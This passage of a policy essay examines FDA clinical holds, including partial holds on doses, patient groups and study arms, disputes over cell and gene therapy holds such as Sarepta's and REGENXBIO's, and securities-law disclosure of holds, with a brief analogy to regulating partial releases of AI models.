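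The favourable reading fits the available evidence somewhat better, although early talks leave some simple problems unsolved, since CDER's reasons for holds include missing certificates of analysis. FDA could learn more from records it already keeps. For each new IND, it could publish anonymously whether staff raised a possible hold, what the sponsor changed, and whether the sponsor withdrew. If most changes corrected serious risks to subjects, there would be less reason to worry about leverage. If many changes concerned matters that could never have justified a hold, sponsors would have good reason to ask for written explanations before agreeing to them.

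## Partial holds on doses, groups of patients and study arms

FDA can stop part of a programme and let the rest run. Nearly a third of CDER's holds in fiscal 2022 were partial. Under FDA's manual for CDER, a hold is full only if it stops every trial under the IND. A partial hold may stop one protocol or part of one. It may also let the trials already proposed go ahead but bar later ones until the sponsor has fixed the deficiencies listed in the hold letter.

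"Part of a protocol" could mean almost anything in the plan of a trial. Partial holds mostly take these forms:

- FDA caps the dose, or the length of time that patients may take the drug.
- FDA stops new enrolment while patients already in the trial continue.
- FDA shuts out one group of patients, such as people with damaged lungs, and lets others join.
- FDA suspends one arm of the trial (the patients who all receive the same treatment) and lets the other arms run.
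- FDA lets the current trial proceed but bars later protocols.

A hold can combine several of these restrictions or change from one to another. The usual rule is that patients come off the drug, but FDA ordinarily intends to stop only new enrolment when it holds a less rigorous study for interfering with a rigorous one, because the patients already taking the drug aren't causing the interference.

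### A cap that rose with the evidence

FDA used a partial hold to limit how high investigators could raise the dose of zorevunersen, which Stoke Therapeutics is developing for Dravet syndrome, a rare, severe and lifelong form of epilepsy. According to Endpoints News' *FDA partially lifts dosing hold on Stoke Therapeutics' pediatric Dravet syndrome study*, FDA imposed the hold because of preclinical data in March 2020, at the same time as it first cleared the company to start trials.

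The cap began at 20 mg, and Global Genes reports that FDA steadily raised it using data from patients at the current dose. By 2023 the trial was testing single doses of 70 mg in patients aged 2 to 18, but FDA still barred repeated doses above 45 mg. Stoke Therapeutics (2024), which was preparing for Phase 3, announced on 7 August 2024 that FDA had removed the hold.

The cap lasted almost four and a half years, but it probably caused a much shorter delay, because Stoke would have had to test the lower doses anyway. A full hold would have left the company with only animal studies to support its case, whereas under the cap each group of patients provided evidence about whether the next dose was safe. Some of the evidence may also have come from trials the cap didn't cover. It applied only to trials in the United States, as Wexler notes in *FDA lifts its partial hold on zorevunersen, Phase 3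 trial possible*, and a separate study was already giving repeated doses of 70 mg.

### Patients who stayed on the drug

In December 2021, FDA stopped some trial participants from taking islatravir and let others continue. Merck was testing the drug to treat and prevent HIV, and some participants had lost lymphocytes, including the CD4+ T cells that HIV attacks. Merck (2021) announced on 13 December that FDA had put six trials on full hold and seven on partial hold.

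Five of the six fully held trials were prevention studies, and the sixth tested an injectable form of islatravir. Participants in all six could no longer receive the drug. Merck offered people in the prevention studies an approved daily pill, and investigators monitored whether their cell counts recovered. The seven partially held trials tested a daily pill combining islatravir with doravirine, an approved HIV drug, in people who already had the virus. Patients already taking the pill stayed on it, but Merck could not enrol anyone else.

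People without HIV had less to gain from an experimental drug, so it was reasonable to protect them more strictly. The size of the harm probably mattered too. aidsmap reports that CD4 counts fell only slightly in people taking islatravir daily, while some people on a higher weekly dose lost half their CD4 cells, and some had counts that fell below the threshold that defines AIDS. Merck's extensive animal studies had not shown this effect, but people and animals metabolise the drug differently.

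Because the harm grew with the dose, Merck could look for a dose low enough to avoid it. *Modeling Confirms Islatravir 0.25 mg Administered Daily Has No Adverse Effect* (Maas, Poland and colleagues, 2026) reports that Merck's modelling predicted no reduction in cell counts at 0.25 mg a day, a third of the earlier daily dose. A Merck spokesperson said in BioSpace's *Merck Resumes Trials on HIV Hopeful, But Drops PrEP Bid For Now* that FDA had reviewed "comprehensive data" before agreeing to lower doses, but did not list what FDA had asked for.

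Merck (2022) announced the new Phase 3 programme on 20 September, about nine months after the hold. FDA kept a partial hold on any study of the daily combination that would use a higher dose than the new one, so the hold now capped the dose instead of stopping enrolment. Merck abandoned the monthly prevention pill. In April 2026, FDA approved the combination with 0.25 mg of islatravir for certain adults whose HIV was already under control (Merck, 2026).

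The approval doesn't prove that a partial hold was necessary, because Merck could also have restarted at the lower dose after a full one. The partial hold mainly benefited the patients already taking the daily pill, who did not have to change treatment while Merck and the FDA worked out a safer dose.

### Shutting out the patients at risk

Ifinatamab deruxtecan is a cancer drug that uses an antibody to carry a toxic substance to the tumour. Daiichi Sankyo and Merck were comparing it with chemotherapy in more than 500 people with small cell lung cancer when more patients than expected died of interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the lungs. BioPharma Dive reports that Daiichi stopped enrolment itself and that FDA then verbally imposed a partial hold in October 2025. Enrolled patients could continue treatment while the company, FDA and an independent committee reviewed the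 safety data. Other trials of the drug were unaffected.

FDA lifted the hold in January 2026. Under the terms reported in Oncology Pipeline's *Ifinatamab back in play in US*, the companies would exclude people at elevated risk of the lung disease, and the independent committee would review safety and efficacy more often and send its assessments directly to FDA. The committee would see unblinded data, which identify the treatment each patient received. European regulators still had the trial on hold at that point.

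This trial became more important in September, when the companies withdrew their application for accelerated approval because the earlier Phase 2 data did not meet FDA's requirements. Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application for Certain Patients* states that the previously held trial has nearly finished enrolling and that its results could support a future application.

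A trial of the lung cancer drug gotistobart similarly excluded a group of patients over doubts about benefit. In October 2024, an independent committee noticed that results might differ between patients with squamous tumours and those with other forms of non-small cell lung cancer. According to MDedge, the developers, OncoC4 and BioNTech, paused enrolment and told FDA, and patients already in the trial continued treatment under the partial hold that followed. The Pharma Letter's *BioNTech notes lifting of partial hold on Phase III trial* (2024) reported the lifting of the hold in mid-December. Reuters reported that the companies would enrol only patients with squamous tumours from then on, based on the available trial data and an understanding with FDA.

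A year later, BioNTech (2025) reported that squamous patients had lived longer on gotistobart than on chemotherapy. This is encouraging, but the data came from an early stage of the trial that was not meant to prove the drug's benefit. If the data include the patients whose results prompted the split, they can't independently confirm that the split was right. A drug can easily appear to work better in one group by chance, and a hold that excludes the other group removes the best opportunity to check whether that happened.

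In both lung cancer trials, the companies had stopped enrolling before the FDA acted, but the hold meant they could no longer restart enrolment on their own judgement.

### Damage to a trial's statistics

*Navigating Clinical Holds*, a guide from the consultancy Camargo, warns that stopping part of a trial midway can cause statistical problems in its data, because the sponsor has departed from methods it set in advance. MacroGenics' trial of lorigerlimab in gynaecological cancers is a recent example of this problem.

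FDA put that trial on partial hold in February 2026, but enrolled patients could keep taking the drug. MacroGenics reported that two patients had suffered a severe loss of platelets and one a severe inflammation of the heart. A fourth had lost infection-fighting white blood cells, gone into septic shock and died. On 8 April, MacroGenics (2026) announced that FDA had lifted the hold under a revised protocol with more safeguards against harm to the blood and heart.

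By the time of the hold, the company had treated 41 of about 60 planned patients at 6 mg/kg. In August MacroGenics reported that it was enrolling 20 more at 3 mg/kg. Its announcements don't present the lower dose as a condition for lifting the hold, but the change still splits the trial between two doses. If the drug shrank tumours in 30 percent of patients at the higher dose and 15 percent at the lower one, pooling all 61 patients would give about 25 percent, which is wrong for both doses. If the company reports the doses separately, it has only 20 patients at the lower one, and three responses among 20 would be compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 38 percent. The original trial also included two cancers, and the new patients all have the same one, so the dose isn't the only difference.

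Such changes cause fewer problems in randomised trials. The new exclusion in the I-DXd trial also applies to patients on chemotherapy, so the comparison between the two treatments stays fair, although it provides less information about the people who are now excluded. The committee's extra reviews need more care, because each look at the results is another chance to mistake random variation for a real effect unless the statisticians allow for it. If FDA suspends a single arm, the statisticians should compare its patients only with people who joined the other arms over the same period.

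Full holds also damage evidence. *Safety and Tolerability of Oral Islatravir Once Monthly as Pre-exposure Prophylaxis* reports on one of Merck's fully held prevention trials. Among people taking islatravir, the average lymphocyte count had fallen by 7.4 percent after three months and 17.4 percent after nine. The first figure is based on 200 people but the second on only 53, probably because the trial stopped before most participants had been in it for nine months. FDA was right to stop healthy people from being given the drug, but the hold made the measurement of harm less precise. Continued monitoring did show that cell counts tended to recover once people stopped taking the drug.

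A partial hold can also leave FDA with no evidence from US patients. In March 2026 it put a hold on the US part of a PepGen trial before any US patient had enrolled. pharmaphorum's *PepGen slumps as FDA places hold on lead drug* reports that the company could continue the trial in several other countries, though the hold would delay the data for a US application.

### When FDA can separate the risk

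A partial hold protects people only if the dangerous part of a trial can be separated from the rest. FDA separated it by dose for islatravir, by patients' risk of lung disease for I-DXd, and by time in the trial for tolebrutinib, Sanofi's drug for multiple sclerosis. In 2022 FDA put late-stage tolebrutinib trials on partial hold after a small number of patients suffered liver injury. Clinical Trials Arena reports that US participants who had completed at least 60 days could continue. That rule makes sense if the injury usually appears early, because people who have passed the dangerous period gain little from stopping.

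Sanofi had also changed its entry criteria to exclude people with existing risk factors for liver damage. Most but not all of the injured patients had such factors, so the exclusion could reduce the danger but not remove it.

Some risks have no such dividing line. If every batch of a drug contains an unidentified impurity, FDA can lower the dose, but it doesn't know what amount would be safe. It can't exclude the most vulnerable patients either, because nobody knows who they are, so a full hold is more sensible.

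FDA also needs to know whether the sponsor is obeying the limit and whether the limit is in the right place. Drug trials are well suited to these checks because the sponsor controls the supply, investigators record the doses, and blood tests can reveal some kinds of harm early. The laboratory signs of liver injury from tolebrutinib, for example, reversed in every case after patients stopped taking the drug. Monitoring is a much weaker safeguard against a reaction that kills patients, and for I-DXd the companies combined monitoring with an exclusion.

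### Limits on an AI model's users, functions and tools

An AI regulator could hold part of a release in a similar way. The closest thing to a dose cap would be a limit on how many requests a user may make, or on how long the model may work without a person checking it. The regulator could restrict the model to customers whose identity the developer has verified, or let existing customers keep using it while barring new ones. It could allow the model to answer questions but not to run code or use the internet. It could also approve the first version but bar new tools until the developer had supplied missing tests.

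Such limits can work for a hosted model, which runs on servers the developer controls and which users reach over the internet. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can check the account, refuse the request and keep a record. It can also tighten a limit or withdraw the model within hours. The developer is in roughly the same position as a drug sponsor that controls the supply. A regulator could inspect the developer's records to see whether it was keeping to the terms.

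Separating out the risk is harder with an AI model than in most drug trials. A model's ability to find security flaws helps both the people repairing software and the people attacking it, so switching off that ability would hurt defenders too. Limits on users may therefore work better than limits on functions. But people can lie about who they are, borrow a verified account or split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent.

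A restricted release would also produce less useful evidence than Stoke's dose cap did. Stoke tested low doses in the same kind of patients who would later receive higher ones. A developer that admits only vetted users will learn about the model's errors and accidents but very little about what criminals would do with it, so six months without incident among vetted users would be a poor reason to open the model to everyone.

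These limits fail once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that the model needs to run. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then use the model without going through the developer. They can connect it to any tools they like and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous tasks. A licence can forbid this, but the developer usually can't see whether users comply and can't recall the copies.

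A regulator would therefore have to act before publication. It could allow hosted use but block release of the weights until the developer produced the missing evidence, much as FDA can let one protocol run while barring the next. Anyone who stole the weights would also escape the limit, so the regulator would need to check how well the developer protects them.

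## Disputes over holds on cell and gene therapies

A partial hold works best when patients can take less of a drug or stop taking it, which is often impossible with gene therapy. Gene therapy delivers genetic material into a patient's cells, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. Doctors give many of these treatments only once. Cell therapy puts living cells into the patient, often the patient's own, engineered in a laboratory. If the treatment does harm, doctors can't remove it, so a hold protects only people who haven't received it yet.

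Many of the patients who need these therapies can't wait long for them. Kweder, a former senior FDA official, and her fellow consultant Hilscher write in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024) that 90 percent of the applications to CBER's cell and gene therapy office were for serious or life-threatening diseases, and half were for rare ones. Reviewers therefore have more reason to be cautious, and sponsors more reason to object, than with an ordinary pill.

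### Why these products are hard to review

Some harms take years to appear. In one gene therapy trial, a routine scan found a brain tumour in a child who had no symptoms, four years after treatment. A Phase 1 trial with one year of follow-up would have missed the tumour.

Animal studies are a weaker guide than usual to the risks of cell and gene therapies. *Overview of Cellular Therapeutics Clinical Trials*, a review article, argues that researchers can't predict the risks of human-derived cells from preclinical data. If human cells behave differently in a mouse, a dose that doesn't harm the mouse is little evidence of a safe dose for people. But the review's claim is too strong for the whole field, because animal studies do sometimes reveal a danger. Health Advances (2023), a consultancy, describes a hold on a BioMarin gene therapy after some treated mice developed liver tumours with pieces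 of the vector in their DNA.

Manufacturing is also harder to control. *Technical and regulatory challenges in cell therapy products* describes differences in the source material and in how well the cells multiply and function. Two batches made by the same method may therefore differ in effect. According to Kweder and Hilscher, FDA's draft guidance of December 2023 allows a hold if the sponsor can't assure a product's potency, its ability to work as intended. They also cite a study of announced holds in which manufacturing problems took 8.4 months on average to resolve, compared with four to six months for other causes.

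Reviewers also have very few patients to learn from when a disease is rare. If a treatment causes cancer in one patient in twenty, there is about a 60 percent chance that a trial of ten patients will produce no cases. If one case does appear, reviewers can't tell from that count whether the true risk is one in five or one in a hundred.

*Regulatory Pathway for Cell and Gene Therapies in the United States* (2024) reports that 96 percent of cell and gene therapy INDs from 1989 to 1999 were terminated, after an average of 8.6 years. For the following decade the figure was 67 percent. Most of these programmes presumably ended for reasons other than a hold, but reviewers in those years had seen very few of these products succeed.

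### A death in 1999 and leukaemia in 2002

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia properly, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Doctors infused a modified cold virus into his liver, and he died four days later after a severe immune reaction. The FDA stopped the trial. Its inspectors found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier participants and had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit. In January 2000, the FDA suspended all human gene therapy trials at the university's institute.

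The wider order was based on how the researchers had run their trial. It made sense to stop their other trials too, even if those tested different treatments, because the FDA can't rely on a team that hasn't reported side effects to report later ones.

The leukaemia cases were harder, because the danger came from the treatment itself. Doctors in Paris had treated boys born without a working immune system, using a retrovirus to insert the missing gene into the DNA of their blood stem cells. Most of the boys recovered. In 2002 one of them developed leukaemia, and a second case followed within months. The virus had inserted itself near a gene that can drive leukaemia and switched it on.

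In January 2003 the FDA halted 27 American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, although it knew of no similar illness among their participants. Later that year, after hearing from outside advisers, it let trials resume case by case. More boys developed leukaemia in the following years, in Britain as well as France, so the FDA was right not to dismiss the first two cases as bad luck. But a permanent ban would have been a mistake, because the treatment had given most of the boys a working immune system, and children without one usually die very young.

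### The reported surge of 2021

*FDAnews' Cell & Gene Therapy Fueled Large Surge in Clinical Holds Last Year* reports that the investment bank Jefferies found a sharp rise in holds in 2021, much of it from cell and gene therapies. CBER's count of holds on these therapies peaked in 2018 and had halved by 2022. The counts probably differ because Jefferies included only holds that companies announced. More listed companies were testing these products by 2021, so announced holds could have risen while the total fell.

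Another common statistic exaggerates the problem. Kweder and Hilscher cite an analysis in which cell and gene therapies accounted for 40 percent of the FDA's holds but only 2 percent of the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The registry includes trials worldwide, and many don't test a drug, so most could never receive an FDA hold. *Applied Clinical Trials' Evolving Tools and Perspectives for the Development of Cell and Gene Therapies* offers a better comparison. Among 255 trials of therapies that used adeno-associated virus (AAV), a common vector, there were 30 holds, or about 12 per 100.

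Bluebird bio's three gene therapies all insert a gene into the patient's blood stem cells. In 2021 the company suspended its sickle cell trials after a participant developed acute myeloid leukaemia, according to *Precisely Targeted Nanoparticles for CRISPR-Cas9 Delivery in Clinical Applications*. Kweder and Hilscher report that FDA placed holds on all three products that year over cases of myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. In 2022 an advisory committee recommended two of the therapies, Zynteglo and Skysona, because it judged that their benefits outweighed the cancer risk, and FDA approved both.

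The sickle cell therapy, now called Lyfgenia, went on hold a second time. This was the year-long partial hold mentioned earlier, which covered patients under 18. A young patient had developed persistent anaemia, which turned out to come from an underlying genetic condition. The company agreed to screen later participants for that condition, and FDA eventually approved Lyfgenia too.

These cases, like other announced holds, are not a representative sample of all holds. A search by Venkatesh and Pacifici, described in CGTLive (2024), found 94 holds on all kinds of products between January 2020 and January 2024, fewer than CBER alone imposed in 2022. About half of the 94 concerned clinical data, 27 manufacturing and 19 preclinical data.

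The famous cases can therefore show how FDA reasons after a patient has been injured, but not how long a typical hold lasts or how often FDA stops a trial without good reason. A product's later approval doesn't prove that the hold on it was unnecessary, since the company may have made the trial safer in the meantime.

### Sarepta and the product that a hold couldn't stop

On 18 July 2025, the FDA put Sarepta's limb girdle muscular dystrophy trials on hold, citing three deaths and an unreasonable and significant risk to participants. *AABB's Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025) reports that all three patients died of acute liver failure. Two were children with Duchenne muscular dystrophy who could no longer walk and had received Elevidys, a gene therapy the FDA had already approved. The third was a 51-year-old in a Phase 1 trial of SRP-9004, a limb girdle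 therapy, according to *CGTLive's FDA Revokes Sarepta's Platform Technology Designation for Muscular Dystrophy Gene Therapy Vector* (2025). Both products use the same AAV vector, AAVrh74.

The hold covered four products, but it probably kept very few patients from treatment. In a filing quoted in *TipRanks' Sarepta LGMD gene therapy trials placed on clinical hold by FDA*, Sarepta said it had paused three of the four programmes two days earlier as part of a restructuring. The Phase 3 trial of the fourth, SRP-9003, had finished dosing its participants in December 2024. The hold mattered for SRP-9003 mainly because it was an obstacle to an application. Global Genes reports that Sarepta planned to discuss accelerated approval with FDA once the hold was lifted.

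FDA couldn't use a clinical hold to stop sales of Elevidys, because an approved product can be sold without an IND. Its leaders asked Sarepta to voluntarily stop shipping the drug, and the patient group PPMD (2025) relayed FDA's statement that the company had refused. Within days, Sarepta stopped shipments. Later that month, FDA agreed that shipments could resume for patients who could still walk.

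FDA could therefore act at once on trials that were treating very few patients, but it in effect needed the company's permission to stop the product connected with two of the three deaths. FDA has other powers over approved products, including suspending a licence, but they are slower. This is a strong reason for reviewers to be careful before approval, particularly with a treatment that can't be reversed once given.

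### REGENXBIO's two holds

In 2026 the FDA twice placed a hold on RGX-121, REGENXBIO's gene therapy for Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease. In the severe form, boys lose mental abilities and usually die in their teens. The company also had a therapy for the related Hurler syndrome, RGX-111. Both therapies deliver a gene for a missing enzyme to the central nervous system.

| Date in 2026 | FDA's decision on RGX-121 | Main reason |
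|---|---|---|
| Announced 28 January | Hold, together with RGX-111 | A brain tumour in a child treated with RGX-111 |
| 7 February | Refusal to approve | Doubts about the trial's evidence of benefit |
| June | Agreement to consider a new application without another study | Existing data sufficient for review |
| Announced 24 August | New hold | Growths in the spines of five participants |

In the January case, REGENXBIO (2026) reported that preliminary tests on the child's tumour showed that the vector had inserted itself into the child's DNA and that a gene which can promote cancer was overactive. This could plausibly explain the tumour, but the company said that nobody had established the cause. It had found no tumours in the nine other patients treated with RGX-111 or the 32 treated with RGX-121.

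Curran Simpson, the company's chief executive, said he was surprised that FDA had also stopped RGX-121, which he called a separate therapy with a good safety record. FDA had cited similarities between the products and between their patients, and a shared risk. The absence of tumours among the 32 RGX-121 patients was limited evidence of safety, because even if the product caused tumours in one patient in twenty, there would be about a 19 percent chance of seeing none in a group that size. The chance of seeing none would actually be higher, because some of the 32 had probably not been followed for four years.

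FDA imposed the hold less than two weeks before it was due to decide on approval, as *Fierce Biotech's FDA puts clinical hold on Regenxbio gene therapies weeks before approval ruling* reported. FDA's stated reasons for refusing approval in February concerned which patients had the severe form of the disease, whether the untreated patients used for comparison were similar enough, and whether a substance in the spinal fluid could predict real benefit. The tumour was not among those reasons, though the timing of the hold might suggest it was.

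After the January hold, REGENXBIO added brain and spine scans to its monitoring. By August these had found a small nodule or cyst in the spines of five boys who had received RGX-121 three to six years earlier. All five were doing well, and radiologists thought the growths were probably benign. REGENXBIO (2026) pointed out that doctors don't normally scan the spines of these patients, so nobody knows how common such growths are in untreated boys.

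*REGENXBIO’s Hunter syndrome gene therapy hit by FDA hold, stymieing resubmission plans*, published by BioSpace, reports five cases among 48 participants, but the company had counted 32 treated patients in January. The rate is 10 percent using the first count and 16 percent using the second. The number of boys who had a spine scan would be a more useful denominator. Scanning untreated boys of the same age would help even more, because it would show whether the disease itself causes the growths.

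The August finding was less alarming than a brain tumour, but it gave the FDA a more direct reason to hold RGX-121 because it came from patients who had received that product. *CGTLive's FDA Places New Clinical Hold On RGX-121 for Hunter Syndrome* (2026) calls the August order a new hold, which implies that the first had ended within seven months. REGENXBIO no longer expects to reapply for approval in the near term.

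### Holds across a shared technology

The best argument for extending a hold to a similar product is that waiting to find out whether the two share a danger puts patients at risk. If FDA had waited for a tumour in a boy treated with RGX-121, that boy would have been harmed before the agency acted. Under CBER's manual, staff weigh what they know about similar products, and the leukaemia cases show why. No patient in the American trials that FDA halted in 2003 had developed leukaemia, but those trials used viruses that could damage DNA in the same way.

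It is difficult to decide which therapies count as the same technology. REGENXBIO says that thousands of patients have received treatments based on its AAV vectors, including Zolgensma, an approved drug for a muscle-wasting disease. If all AAV therapies counted as one technology, a single tumour could halt much of the field. REGENXBIO's Duchenne and retinal programmes use a different viral shell and are given by other routes, and the company said in August that they remained on schedule.

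A better test is to ask which part of the first product could have caused the harm, and which other products share it. For liver failure after Sarepta's treatments, the vector and its dose are obvious possible causes, so it was reasonable to stop the limb girdle products that use the same vector. For the tumour after RGX-111, the suspected cause is a vector inserting itself into cells in a young child's nervous system. RGX-121 shares that feature, while a retinal treatment for elderly patients mostly doesn't.

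The FDA sometimes suspects the wrong part of a therapy when a safety problem appears. Health Advances describes a hold on trials of an Allogene cell therapy after one patient's engineered immune cells showed an abnormal chromosome. The agency reasonably suspected gene editing, which involves cutting DNA. The hold ended after about three months, when the company's investigation had found no link between the abnormality and the editing.

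Sponsors that have argued their products are alike also have less room to object when FDA counts bad results from one product against the others. In June 2025 FDA granted Sarepta a platform technology designation for its vector. This designation can let a company use evidence from one product to support another, and Sarepta's was the only one FDA had granted, according to BioCentury's *As Sarepta loses platform designation, pathway's future is uncertain* (2025). FDA revoked it on the day of the hold because, according to MyChesCo's *FDA Shuts Down Sarepta Gene Therapy Trials After Three Deaths*, there was not enough evidence that the vector was safe across several products.

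Suppose a six-month hold would stop ten children from receiving the sister product. Suppose also that there is a 50 percent chance that it shares the first product's danger, a tumour in one child in twenty. The hold would prevent an average of 0.25 tumours (10 × 0.5 × 0.05). It would also delay treatment for all ten children, and some would permanently lose abilities while they waited, which is a serious harm if the treatment works.

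The hold is easier to defend if FDA learns something from it that protects later patients. Scanning the children who have already received the sister product is a good example, because it can begin at once and exposes no one new to the treatment. FDA should therefore be quick to extend a hold to a sister product when the two share a plausible cause of harm. But it should tell the sponsor which check it needs before lifting the second hold, and should not keep that hold in place until every question about the first product is answered.

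### Late questions and changing demands

Few sponsors think FDA should ignore a death. They complain more about problems FDA could have raised earlier, and about standards that change after a company has designed its trial around them.

Marc Scheineson, the former FDA official quoted earlier, told Pink Sheet that the FDA may start asking questions on day 29, and that sponsors end up producing something like a small marketing application just to run more tests. In the past, he said, adequate toxicology and animal data were enough to start a trial. In March 2023, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House health subcommittee, wrote to CBER's director, Peter Marks, that they thought CBER was holding some trials over issues it could have settled by talking to the sponsor.

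In November 2019, REGENXBIO sued FDA over holds on an eye treatment, claiming that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold in January 2020. The lawsuit may have helped, but the company may also have resolved the problem through FDA's ordinary process during those two months.

At a biopharma conference, Marks attributed the holds to a growing number of trials, inexperienced sponsors, and INDs that lacked key information. Pink Sheet reports that he has also cited his own centre's workload. There is evidence for the first three reasons. The number of INDs at CBER's cell and gene therapy office grew from fewer than 400 in 2014 to 666 in 2020. As early as 2008, *Investigational New Drugs Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration* found that similar deficiencies recurred across cell and gene therapy applications. Later sponsors could therefore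 have anticipated some of FDA's demands.

FDA, rather than the sponsors, is responsible for its reviewers' workload. Kweder and Hilscher argue that a reviewer without time to discuss an issue may default to a hold. FDA planned to hire 132 reviewers for cell and gene therapies, but it struggled to compete with industry salaries and lost experienced staff. If the shortage of reviewers causes unnecessary holds, it harms patients just as a badly designed rule would.

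Confidentiality makes the disagreement worse. A reviewer may ask for an extra test because another company's patient was injured, but can't reveal the details. The sponsor then gets a demand without an explanation, even though FDA thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore the risk. Kweder and Hilscher want FDA to publish more about the dangers of whole classes of product, without identifying the companies. This would address part of the complaint without making the review less strict.

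The most serious recent disputes concern evidence for approval rather than holds, but they involve the same centre and many of the same companies. In September 2025 uniQure reported that its gene therapy had slowed Huntington's disease by 75 percent over three years, based on comparing a small group of treated patients with similar untreated patients from an existing database. The FDA had previously indicated that such data could support an application. In November it said they couldn't, and it wanted a Phase 3 trial in which some patients would have a sham procedure.

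REGENXBIO had a similar experience. According to its account of the February refusal (REGENXBIO, 2026), FDA had agreed to the trial's protocol in principle but now suggested a new study, more patients with longer follow-up, or an untreated control group. Joseph Muenzer, a doctor who specialises in the disease, stressed that the brain damage is irreversible and that families have little time. The sponsors' strongest argument against an untreated control group is that a boy who spends two years in one may lose abilities that later treatment can't restore.

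FDA then reversed itself on both products. *BioSpace's REGENXBIO to resubmit application for Hunter gene therapy* reports that in June 2026 FDA agreed to consider RGX-121 on the existing data, about a week after a similar decision for uniQure. By then Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, had left office, and an acting commissioner had been meeting rare-disease groups. Vinay Prasad, who had succeeded Marks at CBER, has also left. The companies' appeals may have contributed, but the reversals seem to owe more to the change in officials than to new evidence.

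Later events make FDA's earlier caution look better. In September 2026, uniQure's four-year data were weaker than analysts had expected, according to *BioSpace's UniQure snags May Day decision date for Huntington’s gene therapy*. The spinal growths in REGENXBIO's patients became known two months after FDA agreed to look at RGX-121 again. Neither result proves that the treatments are ineffective or dangerous, and FDA has accepted uniQure's application for review. But both came from following the same patients for longer or examining them more closely, which cautious reviewers had reason to want.

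The reviewers have the better case on safety holds, because a gene therapy can't be undone and a new tumour or death is a good reason to change a decision. When the dispute is over evidence for approval, sponsors have a stronger complaint about FDA changing its standards than about the standards being strict. A small company can plan for a demanding standard, but it can't recover the years it spent on a trial design that FDA accepted and later rejected. When FDA departs from its earlier advice, it should explain in writing what new finding or mistake led to the change. This requirement would still let FDA respond at once to a tumour, but would make it harder for the agency to reverse itself merely because different people were in charge.

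## Disclosure of holds by listed companies and the stock market's reaction

REGENXBIO's two holds became public because the company announced them. The public learns of most holds this way, if at all, because the FDA's confidentiality rules usually prevent the agency from announcing them.

### What FDA keeps confidential

Under section 312.130 of the eCFR, FDA will not disclose that an IND exists unless someone has already publicly disclosed or acknowledged it. Naming a trial that FDA has stopped would reveal the IND, so the rule in effect covers holds too. Even when an IND is public, other regulations keep most of the file confidential. FDA occasionally comments on a hold on a well-known product, as it did with Sarepta's in 2025.

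A person who has received an experimental drug can ask the FDA for any safety report about its use in them. The public can also request some information about emergency research conducted without patients' consent. Neither exception entitles a patient considering a trial to read a hold letter.

Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, reports that FDA now encourages sponsors to disclose an IND when they file it. FDA says that companies or third parties already disclose about 96 percent of filings for novel drugs and biological products. But a company can announce a filing and not disclose a later hold, so that figure doesn't show how many holds become public.

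Universities and individual doctors, who file many of the INDs that go on hold, have no shareholders to inform. A private company has investors and may not deceive them when it sells them shares, but it can tell them about a hold in confidence.

### When a listed company has to speak

Securities law doesn't require a listed company to announce everything its investors would like to know. The first test is whether a fact is "material", which means there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its size.

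If a hold reduces a drug's expected value by $100 million, a $500 million company with one product loses a fifth of its value and could hardly call the hold immaterial. A $200 billion company loses 0.05 percent and could reasonably leave the hold out of its announcements. A hold on a study needed for approval is also much more important to investors than a hold on an optional one. When FDA put Biohaven's epilepsy drug opakalim on partial hold in September 2026, some analysts thought the affected study was necessary for approval, according to Alvarado (2026), in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug*.

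A company has no duty to disclose information just because it is material. Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events between quarterly reports, doesn't require them to report clinical holds, though they may do so voluntarily. Stock exchange rules generally call for listed companies to release material news promptly. A company must also avoid half-truths, so it can't tell investors that a trial is on schedule after FDA has stopped it. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the main rule against misleading statements, but a small company that regularly promotes its only trial can't stay silent about a hold for long without misleading investors.

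A company may have to announce a hold based on a phone call, before the hold letter arrives, so its first announcement can be badly wrong even if nobody lied. In 2016 Arrowhead announced a hold on its hepatitis B drug ARC-520 while it was still waiting for the letter. BioPharma Dive reported that FDA's questions came from a study in which monkeys had died after receiving EX1, the substance that carries the drug to the liver. FDA had not indicated that findings in people prompted the hold. Arrowhead didn't expect the hold to delay any of its programmes, but within weeks it abandoned those that used EX1.

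### The Biopure case and the agreement between FDA and the SEC

Biopure made Hemopure, a blood substitute derived from cow's blood. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and several of its executives. The SEC alleged that FDA had put a proposed trial in trauma patients on hold in 2003, citing safety concerns, and that Biopure had kept this from investors for months while describing its dealings with FDA favourably. Biopure settled in 2006 without admitting or denying the allegations.

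The complaint also accused Biopure of misdescribing FDA's response to its marketing application, so the case doesn't show how the SEC would treat a company that only stayed silent about a hold. Shareholders who sue for fraud must also show that the company misled them intentionally or recklessly, which is difficult if the company's only information was a brief phone call from FDA.

Such cases should now be easier for the SEC to investigate. On 31 August 2026 the SEC and FDA signed a memorandum on sharing non-public information, which the SEC (2026) said was meant to protect public health and market integrity. Previously, the SEC had to send FDA a separate written request for records each time, and only certain FDA staff could authorise a reply, according to Mondaq's *FDA-SEC Information Sharing Heightens Focus On Life Science Company Disclosures*. The memorandum sets up standing contacts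 and secure channels, though trade secrets and some commercial information remain under tighter restrictions. The law firm Troutman (2026) lists clinical hold letters among the documents that could now appear in an SEC investigation.

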